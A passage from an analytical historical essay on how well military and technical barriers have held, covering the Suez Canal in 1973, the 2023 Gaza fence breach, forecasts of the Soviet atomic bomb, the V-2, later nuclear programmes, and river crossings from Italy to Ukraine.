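Later in the war, the canal failed as a barrier for Egypt too. On 14 October the Egyptians attacked eastward beyond the cover of their missiles and lost about 250 tanks. They had brought armoured reserves over from the west bank for this attack, and Jennings (2023) points out in *Crossing under Fire* that this left little depth behind their front. An Israeli reconnaissance unit had also found a gap between Egypt's two armies, just north of the Great Bitter Lake, where the canal was unguarded.

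Sharon's division set out for the gap on the evening of 15 October. At about 01:35 the next morning, its paratroopers began crossing in rubber boats and met no resistance on the far bank. The first tank crossed by raft at 06:43. That afternoon, a small force of tanks raided the missile and radar sites that had kept Israeli aircraft away from the battlefield.

The Israelis had far more trouble reaching the canal than crossing it. Egyptian infantry and tanks had dug in beside the approach roads, among the ditches of an old agricultural station that the Israelis called the Chinese Farm. Jennings reports that one brigade had 70 of its 97 tanks damaged or destroyed there, and that about 300 men of Sharon's division died. A 400-ton roller bridge that needed twelve tanks to tow it broke down on the way. Southern Command then stopped sending tanks across for 37 hours because it feared that the Egyptians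 would cut off those already on the west bank.

Engineers began assembling a second bridge at about 06:00 on 17 October. By then the Egyptians had found the crossing site and were shelling and bombing it heavily, but the engineers finished the bridge. When the fighting ended, Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army.

Egyptian headquarters heard of the crossing almost as soon as it began, but it underestimated the Israeli force and sent units against it a few at a time. Farmland with soldiers in the ditches delayed the Israelis much longer than 200 metres of undefended water. This comparison somewhat understates the canal's value as an obstacle, because Israel had built boats, rafts and bridges to cross it. There is also no Egyptian estimate to compare with the result.

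### The Gaza barrier

In December 2021 Israel completed a new barrier along its 65-kilometre border with Gaza. It took about three and a half years to build and cost 3.5 billion shekels, or $1.1 billion. The barrier had a steel fence more than six metres high, with cameras, radar and other sensors. Soldiers in nearby bases could remotely fire machine guns positioned on the border. An underground concrete wall with its own sensors was meant to stop tunnels of the kind that Hamas had used for attacks in 2014.

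Benny Gantz, then the defence minister, said that the project put an "iron wall" between Hamas and the people of southern Israel, which suggests an absolute barrier. It may have been close to that against tunnels, because in 2023 Hamas attacked above ground instead, coming through the fence, over it on paragliders and round it by sea.

It began at about 06:30 on a Saturday that was also a Jewish holiday. Hamas fired thousands of rockets, which sent many soldiers into shelters. Small drones dropped explosives on the cameras, communications masts and remote-controlled guns. Fighters then blew holes in the fence, and bulldozers widened some of them. According to the Israeli army's later count, more than 1,000 attackers crossed in the first half-hour and about 5,000 over the whole morning. The army had 767 soldiers on the border:

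soldiers per kilometre = 767 ÷ 65 ≈ 12

Not all of them were on duty, and many were asleep. The attackers killed about 1,200 people that day and took 251 hostages.

### What the inquiries found

The army published the main findings of its own investigations in February 2025. Its commanders had believed that Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting a war. They had planned for a raid through eight points at most, but Hamas used about sixty routes. The investigations found that the army had depended too heavily on the fence and on receiving a warning, and had no adequate plan for a large surprise attack. The night before the attack, intelligence officers noticed suspicious signs, including Hamas members switching their phones to Israeli SIM cards, but senior commanders did not think an attack was imminent.

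Hamas fighters overran the headquarters of the division responsible for the border, and for several hours the army did not know how large the attack was. The army's inquiry into Nir Oz, a village near the fence, found that the first soldiers got there about six hours after the attackers arrived and about 40 minutes after the last of them left.

In November 2025 a panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the army's investigations and judged several inadequate. It concluded that the failure had developed over years and happened despite very good intelligence. That intelligence included a Hamas attack plan that Israeli officers had obtained more than a year before the attack and called "Jericho Wall". The plan described using drones against the cameras and guns before crossing the fence in large numbers. Officers who read it thought Hamas could not carry it out.

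The army ran or commissioned these investigations, and they did not cover decisions by the government, which had its own reasons for thinking that Hamas wanted quiet. They are still strong evidence that the army relied on the barrier, because the army was admitting its own mistake.

In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Shmuel Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, separates surprises by a known enemy from threats that nobody had considered. He places the attacks of 1973 and 2023 in the first group, and argues that Israel recovered quickly in 2023 because it already knew a great deal about Hamas. He writes that Israeli agencies began challenging one another's assumptions after 1973, partly through an official devil's advocate. The 2023 attack suggests that Betts was right to doubt such remedies, although nobody can count the mistakes they prevented in the fifty years between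 the two attacks.

### Would a stronger defence have been enough?

A better defence of the canal might well have lengthened the crossing from 16 hours to 24, the lower Israeli estimate. The crews with the pumps worked from open wooden boats for two or three hours, and tanks in position on the sand wall could have fired straight down at them. The Egyptians expected this, which is one reason they planned for 10,000 deaths.

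Israel probably could not have made the crossing take the estimated 48 hours. It would have had to triple the time the crossing took, against 2,000 guns and infantry armed with missiles. Its air force hit the bridges repeatedly, but Egyptian engineers could replace a damaged section in about an hour. The estimate would have been more plausible if the Egyptians had used explosives and bulldozers, so part of the error was failing to account for the pumps.

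There is no public estimate of how many hours the Gaza fence would delay an attack, so none can be tested. The fence appears to meet the engineers' rule about covering fire, since soldiers watched it through cameras and had guns trained on it. But that cover depended on equipment in exposed positions, which drones could disable in a few minutes. Soldiers at the fence with their own weapons would have been harder to put out of action all at once.

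More soldiers could have fought the attackers at the gaps, though they would not have made the steel fence much harder to blow up. In the first half-hour, the army's 767 soldiers faced a force little larger than their own, although the attackers could choose where to concentrate. With twice as many soldiers, awake and in position, the army might have contained that first group and stopped later groups from following through the same gaps. Whether the soldiers would have been awake at 06:30 on a holiday depended on the warning, which commanders had discussed overnight and decided could wait until morning.

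## Do shortages of material and knowledge last longer? The atomic bomb and the long-range rocket

Attackers crossed the Suez Canal and the Gaza fence within a day. A shortage of material or knowledge should last longer as a barrier, because a rival has to find, buy or learn what it lacks. The Soviet atomic bomb is a good test because American generals, scientists and intelligence analysts often estimated between 1944 and 1949 when the Soviet Union would have one, and we can compare their dates with that of the first Soviet test, 29 August 1949.

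### The estimates

To build a bomb, a country had to find uranium. It then had to either separate out the rare form that can sustain an explosion, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, or use a reactor to turn some of the rest into plutonium. Finally, it had to design a weapon. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, forecasters disagreed about how hard these steps were and how capable the Soviets were.

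General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviets would need about 10 years to build a bomb at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and that 20 was more likely.

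In public Groves based these figures on the weakness of Soviet industry. In a 1948 magazine article, described in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, he wrote that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints in 1945. He also had a secret reason for confidence, the Combined Development Trust, which he had set up and through which the United States and Britain bought up uranium ore around the world. Gordin writes that the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. In the letter reporting that figure, Groves (1945) claimed only that the Trust's member nations controlled 97 per cent of output from countries already producing uranium. The figure did not include ore that a country might find if it started looking, and few had looked, because before the war uranium was useful mainly as a yellow pigment.

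Other people with secret knowledge gave much shorter estimates. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his deputy James Conant wrote to the secretary of war in September 1944 that any nation with good scientific resources could reach the current American position in three or four years. The Americans were then about ten months from their first test, so this implied a Soviet bomb between mid-1948 and mid-1949. In June 1945 Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium plant, told a government committee that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a similar plant. War on the Rocks reports that Groves grew more confident in his own estimate as he heard the industrialists' evidence, but Carpenter's figure did little to support that estimate.

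| Estimate | Date it implied for a Soviet bomb | Error against August 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Mid-1948 to mid-1949 | Up to about a year too early |
| Groves, September 1945 | About 1955 | 6 years too late |
| Groves, October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Groves, November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
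| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | Late 1947 | Nearly 2 years too early |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists, 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| CIA, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | A few months to 4 years too late |
| CIA, July 1948, "most probable" | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 16 months too late |

Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that shorter estimates were more accurate. Bush and Conant were an exception, since they knew nearly everything that Groves did and came closest. Gordin also warns that the forecasters were often estimating different things. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the physics, running a reactor, testing a weapon or owning a stockpile. Few forecasters specified which they meant, so "five years" remained a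 credible estimate in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

### Where the Soviet ore came from

The CIA's analysts relied on the ore shortage more openly than Groves did. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that Soviet secrecy had cut them off from scientific papers, so they tried to estimate the programme's progress from things they thought they could measure. Uranium supply seemed the easiest because geologists had surveyed the Soviet Union before the war. The richest ore available to the Americans was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. From 1946 Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. The analysts believed these restrictions were working, and they increasingly favoured 1953 as the date of the first Soviet bomb.

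The Soviet Union was indeed short of uranium in 1945. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the programme's beginnings to a radium mine in Central Asia that prospectors had found at the end of the nineteenth century. During the war the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had very little uranium for experiments. But in 1945 Soviet search teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, later recalled Kurchatov saying that this find had saved about a year.

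By 1946 the Soviets were also mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about. Most of their ore, however, came from countries the Red Army had occupied. A State Department (1949) note on the intelligence estimate of 1 July 1949 puts Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons came from abroad:

share from abroad = 470 ÷ 570 ≈ 700 ÷ 850 ≈ 82 per cent

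Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, supplied 250 to 400 tons, and Czechoslovakia 200 to 250. This was substitution, because the Soviets took ore from neighbouring countries, which prewar surveys of Soviet territory did not cover. By 1949 the Americans knew about these mines but still underestimated them. According to the note, the Soviets would exhaust the Saxon deposits in about a year, but by 1990 the East German mines had produced some 220,000 tons of uranium.

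The CIA also had direct evidence that the ore estimate was too low. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore. A month later the plant was sending 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made three to five tons a year. No industry except uranium production needed so much calcium of that purity, and shipping papers later showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. The analysts calculated that the monthly shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

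In a report of June 1947, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium suggested two large plutonium reactors. But they concluded that the programme was going badly, because the estimated Soviet uranium reserves were too small for a project of that size. In effect, they used the estimate to dismiss the best evidence against it. Steury quotes a CIA scientist who blamed hubris, but also suggests that analysts trained in science were more comfortable with geological surveys than with reports from spies.

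Even the CIA's own figures were high enough for a first bomb. The June 1947 report credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide already in hand. About 85 per cent of that weight is uranium, and the first Soviet plutonium reactor needed a load of roughly 150 tons:

uranium in hand ÷ one reactor load = (514 × 0.85) ÷ 150 ≈ 2.9

Even after losses in processing, there was enough ore to fill the reactor. A shortage on this scale would have limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could build in the 1950s, but it could not have prevented a test in 1949.

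The same report contained a much better forecast. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had just started a small experimental reactor and would then advance as fast as the Americans, who had taken 957 days from their first reactor to their first test. This put the first Soviet test in January 1950, which the report called the "absolute lower limit". The first Soviet reactor had actually started on 25 December 1946, and the test came 978 days later. The analysts' worst case had the pace almost exactly right but placed the reactor's start about five months too late.

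### "Mid-1953", three weeks after the test

The CIA last predicted a Soviet bomb for mid-1953 on 20 September 1949, 22 days after the Soviets had tested one. A memorandum of that date, included in a collection of documents published by the CIA (1994), gives mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Several accounts are therefore correct that the CIA was still making this prediction after the test. Steury, however, writes that it last appeared on 24 August, five days before the test.

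By then other parts of the government had evidence that the Soviets had tested a bomb. On 3 September an American weather plane with special filters had picked up radioactive dust between Japan and Alaska (Burr 2009). On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman a report whose first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia (Burr 2019, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*). On 20 September, the date of the memorandum, a panel that included Bush confirmed the Soviet test to the air force. The people who wrote the memorandum probably did not know any of this. Marc Bloch had complained of a similar separation in the French army.

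In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA's error was only "a few months". This was true of the earliest possible date, mid-1950, but not of the most probable one, mid-1953, which the committee's chairman then read aloud. A week later the CIA's revised memorandum, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), compared the test with the mid-1950 date and left out mid-1953.

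The flight was part of a monitoring system that the United States had begun to organise in 1947. In Dewar's terms it was a signpost, and it worked, but it could only detect a bomb after the Soviets had exploded one. The Americans could have had a warning from the calcium more than two years earlier.

It is harder to show how far the United States relied on the shortage. Gordin calls the expected length of the American monopoly a crucial influence on policy, but estimates varied so widely that an official could find one to support almost any plan. The American response to the Soviet test is better evidence. Burr notes that the test helped prompt an April 1950 report that called for massive military spending, which suggests that officials had thought they could put off such spending while the monopoly lasted.

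### What espionage saved

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. A summary of his work by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives a looser range of months or even years, and quotes a letter in which Kurchatov told a party official that the material provided "very important guidelines for our research".

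If Holloway is right, without their spies the Soviets would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. Szilard, Seitz and Bethe, and the British committee all gave dates around 1951, so they may have judged Soviet science and industry accurately and missed only the espionage. The CIA's estimate of mid-1953 would still have been about two years too late, and Groves's longest estimate about 14 years too late. Groves knew more about the spying than any of the other forecasters, but according to Gordin he seems not to have taken it into account.

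Even with stolen designs, the Soviets still needed ore, reactors and chemical plants. The New York Review of Books notes that Kurchatov could not show the wartime reports to most of his colleagues, so they often had to repeat the work. Gordin thinks Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviets most: a shortage of uranium, ruined industry and the needs of civilians. But he thinks Groves was wrong to assume normal conditions, because Stalin could direct the entire economy towards the bomb, strip factories from Eastern Europe and ignore the harm to his own people.

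A rough calculation suggests how much time these shortages bought. The Americans took about 3.5 years to build a bomb. The Soviets took about four from August 1945, when Stalin ordered a full-scale programme, and espionage had saved them one or two:

delay from all Soviet handicaps ≈ (4 − 3.5) + (1 to 2) = 1.5 to 2.5 years

The calculation assumes that the two efforts were otherwise equal, but the Soviets had begun some of the physics during the war and knew from the start that a bomb would work. If Khariton remembered correctly that 100 tons of captured uranium oxide saved a year, the shortage of ore could explain much of the delay.

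This was a far longer delay than any of the terrain barriers provided. But compared with what planners expected, the result was much the same. The Germans had reached the Meuse in 17 per cent of the time that the French staff expected. For Groves's longest estimate, counting from November 1945:

actual time ÷ planned time = 3.75 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.19

### Lindemann and the V-2

In 1943 British intelligence received reports that Germany was building a long-range rocket at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that the rocket existed. The fullest insider's account is *Most Secret War* (1978), the memoir of R. V. Jones, an intelligence officer who argued against Lindemann. Jones had been Lindemann's student and admired him, but he was describing an argument he had won.

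Britain's rocket experts had worked mostly with cordite, a solid fuel, and they assumed that Germany would use something similar. Solid fuel burns inside its own container, so the whole container has to be made of heavy steel to withstand the great heat and pressure. The experts therefore expected a rocket of 60 tons or more that would need an enormous launcher. Lindemann thought such a rocket impractical, and suggested that the objects in photographs of Peenemünde might be dummies meant to distract the British from something else.

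The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. It kept them in light tanks and pumped them into a small combustion chamber, which was the only large part that had to withstand the full heat and pressure. It weighed about 13 tons at launch, made up of a warhead of about one ton, roughly three tons of structure and nearly nine tons of fuel. The full rocket therefore weighed 3.2 times as much as the empty one, and this ratio largely determines how fast a rocket can go. If *w* is the weight of the warhead and *s* is the weight of the structure for each ton of fuel, the fuel needed to reach the ratio is:

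fuel = 2.2*w* ÷ (1 − 2.2*s*)

For the V-2, *s* was about 0.34, which gives the actual launch weight of about 13 tons. If a heavier casing raised *s* to 0.43, a rocket with the same warhead would need about 41 tons of fuel and weigh about 59 tons. Above 0.45, no single-stage rocket of any size would work. The British experts did not reach their figure this way, and they expected a much larger warhead. But the formula shows that modestly overestimating the casing's weight can make a practical weapon seem absurdly heavy.

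This was the same kind of error as Stark's 75 feet, since the British had treated a limit of their own technology as a limit on Germany's. It was also less excusable, because the American physicist Robert Goddard had flown a liquid-fuel rocket in 1926, and Isaac Lubbock, an engineer with a Shell company, was testing a liquid-fuel rocket engine in England during the war. British officials consulted him in the autumn of 1943, but Lindemann still expected the long-range rocket to prove a myth. By August 1944, with the help of wreckage from Sweden and Poland, Jones had worked out that the rocket weighed about 12 tons. The first V-2s hit London on 8 September.

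Lindemann was right about some of the wider questions. He thought a pilotless aircraft more likely than a rocket, and Germany built one, the V-1, which reached London three months before the V-2. He also thought a large rocket would be a wasteful way to deliver explosives, and most historians of the V-2 agree.

His mistake does not count as a failed barrier assumption, because the government did not rely on it. In August 1943 the Royal Air Force bombed Peenemünde heavily, which probably delayed the rocket by some weeks. Once the V-2 was in use, better estimates of its weight would not have helped much, since no defence could stop it in flight. The attacks on London ended in March 1945, when the Allied advance forced the last launching crews out of range.

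### Bush and the intercontinental rocket

The following December, Vannevar Bush testified to the Senate committee on atomic energy about a much larger rocket. Some writers were predicting one that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and land it on a chosen city. Bush said that nobody in the world knew how to build such a thing and that nobody would for a very long time. He told the senators, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking."

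The Soviet R-7 made the first successful flight of an intercontinental missile on 21 August 1957, although its dummy warhead broke up on the way down. The American Atlas failed on its first flight that June and succeeded in December. The R-7's flight came 11 years and 8 months after Bush's testimony, but Bush gave no number of years, so we cannot calculate a ratio. He was right about 1945, and his remark was sound advice for an official deciding whether to build defences that decade, though Clarke treats it as a failure of nerve.

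It was worse advice for anyone deciding whether to begin research. In 1947 the air force cancelled its main project for an intercontinental missile. The immediate reason was a lack of money, but the belief that such a weapon was far off made the project easier to cut. Work resumed in 1951 and became urgent only in 1954. The technical barrier lasted more than a decade, and the United States failed to use several of those years to develop the missile.

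Bush's specification also went out of date. The plutonium bomb of 1945 weighed nearly five tons and had to land close to its target. By 1954 American designers could see that they would soon have much lighter and far more powerful hydrogen bombs. The air force had wanted half of its missiles to land within 1,500 feet of the target. A panel under the mathematician John von Neumann advised that two or three miles would be good enough. Engineers never had to build the rocket Bush had called impossible, because progress in bomb design had made an easier one sufficient.

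Bush had been the most accurate of the well-informed forecasters on the Soviet bomb, but a year later he was probably too pessimistic about missiles. With only two forecasts, the difference may be chance. It may also be that judging how soon a rival could repeat something the Americans had nearly finished was easier than judging something nobody had done.

### Later nuclear programmes

Since 1949 more countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about whether shortages still hold them back. In "The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes" (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the technology is now within reach of many states, including developing ones, and that export controls are a weak defence.

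His argument is about the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins uranium gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier form of uranium collects near the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre a little richer in the form that bombs need. Engineers enrich the gas further by passing it through many machines in sequence. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, was one of the captured specialists who helped the Soviet programme develop a simple centrifuge, and he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia around 1960. A centrifuge plant is far smaller than the wartime American plants and uses much less electricity, so a country no longer needs industry on the scale that Groves thought decisive.

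Kemp studied centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. He found that most had succeeded without much foreign help, often with small teams and ordinary machine tools. Export bans achieve little against a country that can make its own parts. Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, concluded nearly the opposite about how easy weapons are to build. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and a related article in *Foreign Affairs*, he compared nuclear weapons programmes that began before and after 1970. All seven of the earlier ones produced a bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten later ones, three succeeded, six failed and Iran's was unresolved when he wrote. The successes took about 17 years on average, even though they could draw on decades of published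 science.

Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If six failures had fallen at random among the 16 completed programmes, the chance that all six would be among the nine later ones is:

(9 choose 6) ÷ (16 choose 6) = 84 ÷ 8,008 ≈ 0.01

Hymans attributes the slowdown mainly to bad management. In many of the later programmes, rulers interfered with their scientists, set impossible deadlines and promoted people for loyalty, so the teams never developed the practical skill that written plans do not convey. The Soviet bomb is hard to explain with this theory, since few scientists have worked under a more frightening ruler than Stalin. A possible explanation, from Holloway's history, is that Stalin's government spared its physicists much of the political interference that ruined Soviet genetics.

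Kemp and Hymans agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither thinks export controls are the main reason so few states have nuclear weapons. They also define success differently, which is the problem of specification that Gordin describes. Kemp counts a programme as successful once it has working centrifuges, while Hymans requires a bomb. A country could quickly learn to enrich uranium, as Kemp expects, and then take many years to run thousands of centrifuges reliably and design a weapon.

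Kemp and Hymans studied different samples, and each sample favours its author's conclusion. Kemp's includes rich industrial countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, which had good engineers and no need to hide their work. Hymans's later group includes governments that faced sanctions, air strikes or pressure from allies. Taiwan gave up its programme under American pressure, and Libya surrendered its centrifuge parts in 2003 as part of a diplomatic settlement. Some of these programmes might have succeeded with more time.

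Iraq's programme supports parts of both arguments, and it is unusually well documented because international inspectors seized many of its records after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq got round export controls partly by building electromagnetic separators, which the Americans had used in the 1940s and later abandoned as inefficient. Foreign governments were not watching for them, which supports Kemp's view that technical denial is weak. But after about a decade of work and enormous spending, Iraq had produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, and Hymans blames the regime's treatment of its own scientists.

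To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to date the same steps in every programme and find out what caused each delay. The steps would include the decision to start, the first working centrifuge, the first bomb's worth of enriched uranium and a usable weapon. If well-run programmes lost years waiting for parts they could not buy, export controls work better than Kemp believes. If such programmes made their own parts and passed each stage quickly, while badly run ones stalled despite having imported equipment, Hymans is right that management matters more than access to technology. Neither result would be very secure, because fewer than twenty countries have tried to build a bomb, and several have never released their records.

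## How often do barriers hold?

Hymans could compare successes with failures because so few countries have tried to build a nuclear bomb. Nobody has compiled a list of the rivers, forests and straits that planners have relied on, and in most of the famous cases the planners were wrong. If the selection view is right, many other barriers held. The English Channel held in 1940, and two Ukrainian rivers have held since 2022.

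### The English Channel in 1940

After France fell in June 1940, the Channel was the main obstacle between the German army and Britain. On 16 July Hitler ordered preparations for a landing, code-named Sea Lion. The landing could go ahead only if his air force first left the Royal Air Force too weak to attack the crossing.

The German army wanted to land on a wide front, from Ramsgate to Lyme Bay. The navy, which had lost ten destroyers off Norway that spring, replied that it could protect only a narrow corridor near Dover. Halder, who had also doubted the Meuse crossing, said he might as well put the troops through a sausage machine. The army and navy compromised on nine divisions between Folkestone and Brighton. Germany had almost no landing craft, so the navy collected about 2,000 river barges, many of which needed tugs. British bombers sank or damaged roughly a tenth of the barges in port.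 On 17 September, with the Royal Air Force undefeated and autumn approaching, Hitler postponed the landing indefinitely.

Britain relied on this barrier. In August the government sent about 150 tanks to Egypt, although it had few to defend its own coast. But it also covered the Channel with warships and aircraft, and kept an army behind the beaches. In 1974 former British and German officers played out the landing as a war game at the British army's academy, Sandhurst. The German side put about 90,000 men ashore, but British warships then cut off their supplies, and only about 15,000 got back to France. The result depended on the umpires' judgement, but it suggests that the water alone would not have stopped the first wave. Mearsheimer's argument about the stopping power of water has the same difficulty, because it is hard to separate the effect of the water from that of the defending forces.

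### The Donets near Bilohorivka in May 2022

The Siverskyi Donets, in eastern Ukraine, is a much smaller obstacle. It averages 8 feet deep and is 115 to 230 feet wide, according to *Russian River Crossing Failure During the Battle of the Siverskyi Donets* (Kindy, 2025). Russian troops wanted to cross it near the village of Bilohorivka and surround the Ukrainians holding the cities of Severodonetsk and Lysychansk.

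Ukrainian engineers worked out in advance where the Russians would try to cross. They knew that Russian doctrine favours bends in a river, and on 7 May they scouted the banks. One engineer, who calls himself Maxim, estimated that a bridge at the most likely place would need eight pontoon sections and at least two hours' work. The next day the Russians hid the site with smoke and burning vegetation, and there was also fog. According to Witcomb, who runs a course at the U.S. Army Engineer School, the Ukrainians heard boats and sent drones, which confirmed that the Russians were building a bridge. Ukrainian artillery opened fire 20 minutes later, and aircraft followed. After a day of fighting, the bridge had been destroyed and some of the Russians were stranded on the Ukrainian side. The Russians tried to build another bridge, but Ukrainian aircraft destroyed that too.

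Sources disagree on the number of attempts and the losses. The Association of the United States Army's *Paper Urges Army to Prioritize River Crossing Operations* counts three failed attempts. Satellite images in CEOBS's *Examples of environmental harm in Ukraine* show the ruins of three pontoon bridges. Army Times' *US troops practice water crossings after Russia's bloody failures* (2023) reports four bridges and at least 400 dead. Ukraine's armed forces claimed to have thwarted nine attempts by 13 May, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *In the Donbas, the Armed Forces bombed the occupiers' crossing* (2022).

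Estimates of equipment losses vary just as widely. 19FortyFive, a defence website, reproduces two open-source counts published a day apart, one of about 33 items and the other of 73. CEOBS, a charity that monitors the environmental damage of wars, estimates 93, including 51 tanks. Kindy puts the dead at 300 to 1,000. The Russian defence ministry said instead that Russian artillery had destroyed a Ukrainian pontoon bridge. But Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian forces destroy pontoon bridge over Siversky Donets River* (2022) also quotes the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which judged that the Russians had taken "devastating losses".

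The Ukrainians guarded this river without occupying its bank. Kindy writes that they stayed back to protect their men and to make the Russians feel safe. Israel had also guarded the Gaza fence remotely, with cameras and guns, but Hamas disabled them before it crossed. At Bilohorivka the Russians did not shell the Ukrainian guns or bring air defences up to the bridge, and Witcomb thinks they expected an unopposed crossing. Kindy believes the Russians might have succeeded with artillery, air defence and air support.

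Both officers wrote to teach a lesson, and both depend heavily on Maxim's account, which nobody has verified. Kindy also interprets the 20 minutes before the guns opened fire as a deliberate delay to let vehicles gather on the near side. In the passage he quotes, Maxim mentions only the interval, which may be how long the artillery took to open fire.

The river stopped the Russians where they tried to cross it, but it did not protect the two cities for long. CEOBS notes that the Russians later advanced on them by a route that needed no crossing, and had taken both by early July.

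### The lower Dnipro since November 2022

In November 2022 Russian troops withdrew from the city of Kherson to the east bank of the Dnipro and blew up the bridges behind them. Months of Ukrainian rocket fire on the crossings had made it too hard to supply an army on the west bank. In June 2023, after the destruction of the Kakhovka dam flooded the lower river, British intelligence reported that Russia was probably moving some troops from the east bank to other sectors. If so, Russian commanders were relying on the river as a barrier.

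That October, Ukrainian marines crossed in small boats and took part of Krynky, a village on the east bank about 30 kilometres upstream of Kherson. They held on for about nine months, and Russia took heavy losses trying to drive them out. But the Ukrainians never managed to build a bridge. Russia attacked the boats and landing places with drones, artillery and glide bombs, so the marines depended on what small boats and drones could bring. Ukraine got at most a handful of vehicles across. It gave up the position in the summer of 2024, and Ukrainian journalists later reported about 260 dead and nearly 800 missing.

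At Suez, Egyptian tanks began crossing about ten hours after the attack started, but at Krynky no tank force followed the infantry in nine months. The Dnipro stopped an invasion, though not a raid, and at the start of 2026 the front in the Kherson region still followed the river. Both armies covered it, largely with drones. Drones make a crossing much harder to hide than it was in 1973, when Israel's first paratroopers met nobody on the far bank. These two Ukrainian cases may therefore overstate how well rivers held in earlier wars. The attackers' weaknesses also helped the defenders. Janes' *NATO moves to enhance wet gap crossing capability* quotes the British defence ministry's view that Russia had struggled with the coordination that large crossings under fire require.

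### Counting river crossings

Three barriers chosen because they held cannot show how often barriers hold. That requires a sample that someone collected without regard to the outcome. The closest is in The Dupuy Institute's *Amphibious and River Crossing Engagements in the Italian Campaign 1943-44* (2019). The institute, an American research organisation, has coded 141 engagements from that campaign, and 16 were river crossings. It compares them with other attacks over similar ground:

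| Attacks in Italy, 1943–44 | Cases | Attacker won | Attackers per defender | Attackers lost per defender lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, river crossing | 8 | 5 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| British, other | 6 | 3 | 1.71 | 1.08 |
| American, river crossing | 6 | 4 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| American, other | 17 | 10 | 1.72 | 0.78 |
| German, river crossing | 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 1.88 |
| German, other | 5 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

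Adding up the rows gives:

attackers' wins at rivers = 10 ÷ 16 ≈ 63 per cent

attackers' wins elsewhere = 15 ÷ 28 ≈ 54 per cent

Attackers did slightly better at rivers than elsewhere, probably because commanders chose to cross when they had enough men. They averaged 1.9 men per defender at rivers and about 1.7 elsewhere. In a larger set of division-level battles, in Lawrence's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus the 752 Case Division-level Data Base* (2019), attackers with 1.5 to 2 men per defender won 66 per cent of the time. On that comparison, rivers made little difference to who won.

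The table suggests that attackers lost more men when they had to cross rivers, but two days account for most of the difference for the Americans. In January 1944 the 36th Infantry Division tried to cross the Rapido and lost 12 men for every German lost on the first day and 48 on the second. Lawrence (2019), in *Amphibious and River Crossing attacks in Italy 1943-44*, reports that the Americans won all four of the other engagements, with a loss ratio of 0.82.

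Sixteen cases are too few for a reliable rate. The defenders won six, or 38 per cent, but if the crossings were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly lie between 18 and 61 per cent. Two of the cases, the two German attacks at the Moletta, may not have been real crossings. A reader of Lawrence's article pointed out that the Moletta may have been little more than a stream, and that the Germans may already have been across it in one of the attacks. Without those two cases, the defenders won five of 14, or 36 per cent, which is almost the same rate. Lawrence says that researchers would need many more cases.

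The U.S. Army Concepts Analysis Agency's *Database of Battles* (1991) is a much larger collection. It covers more than 600 battles since 1600 and records the terrain, the weather, the plan of attack and the winner. Helmbold and Khan (1986), in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, analysed an early version with 601 battles. They found no trend over 400 years in the share of battles that attackers won, and the ratio of forces predicted victory poorly. Their main findings do not include a success rate for river crossings.

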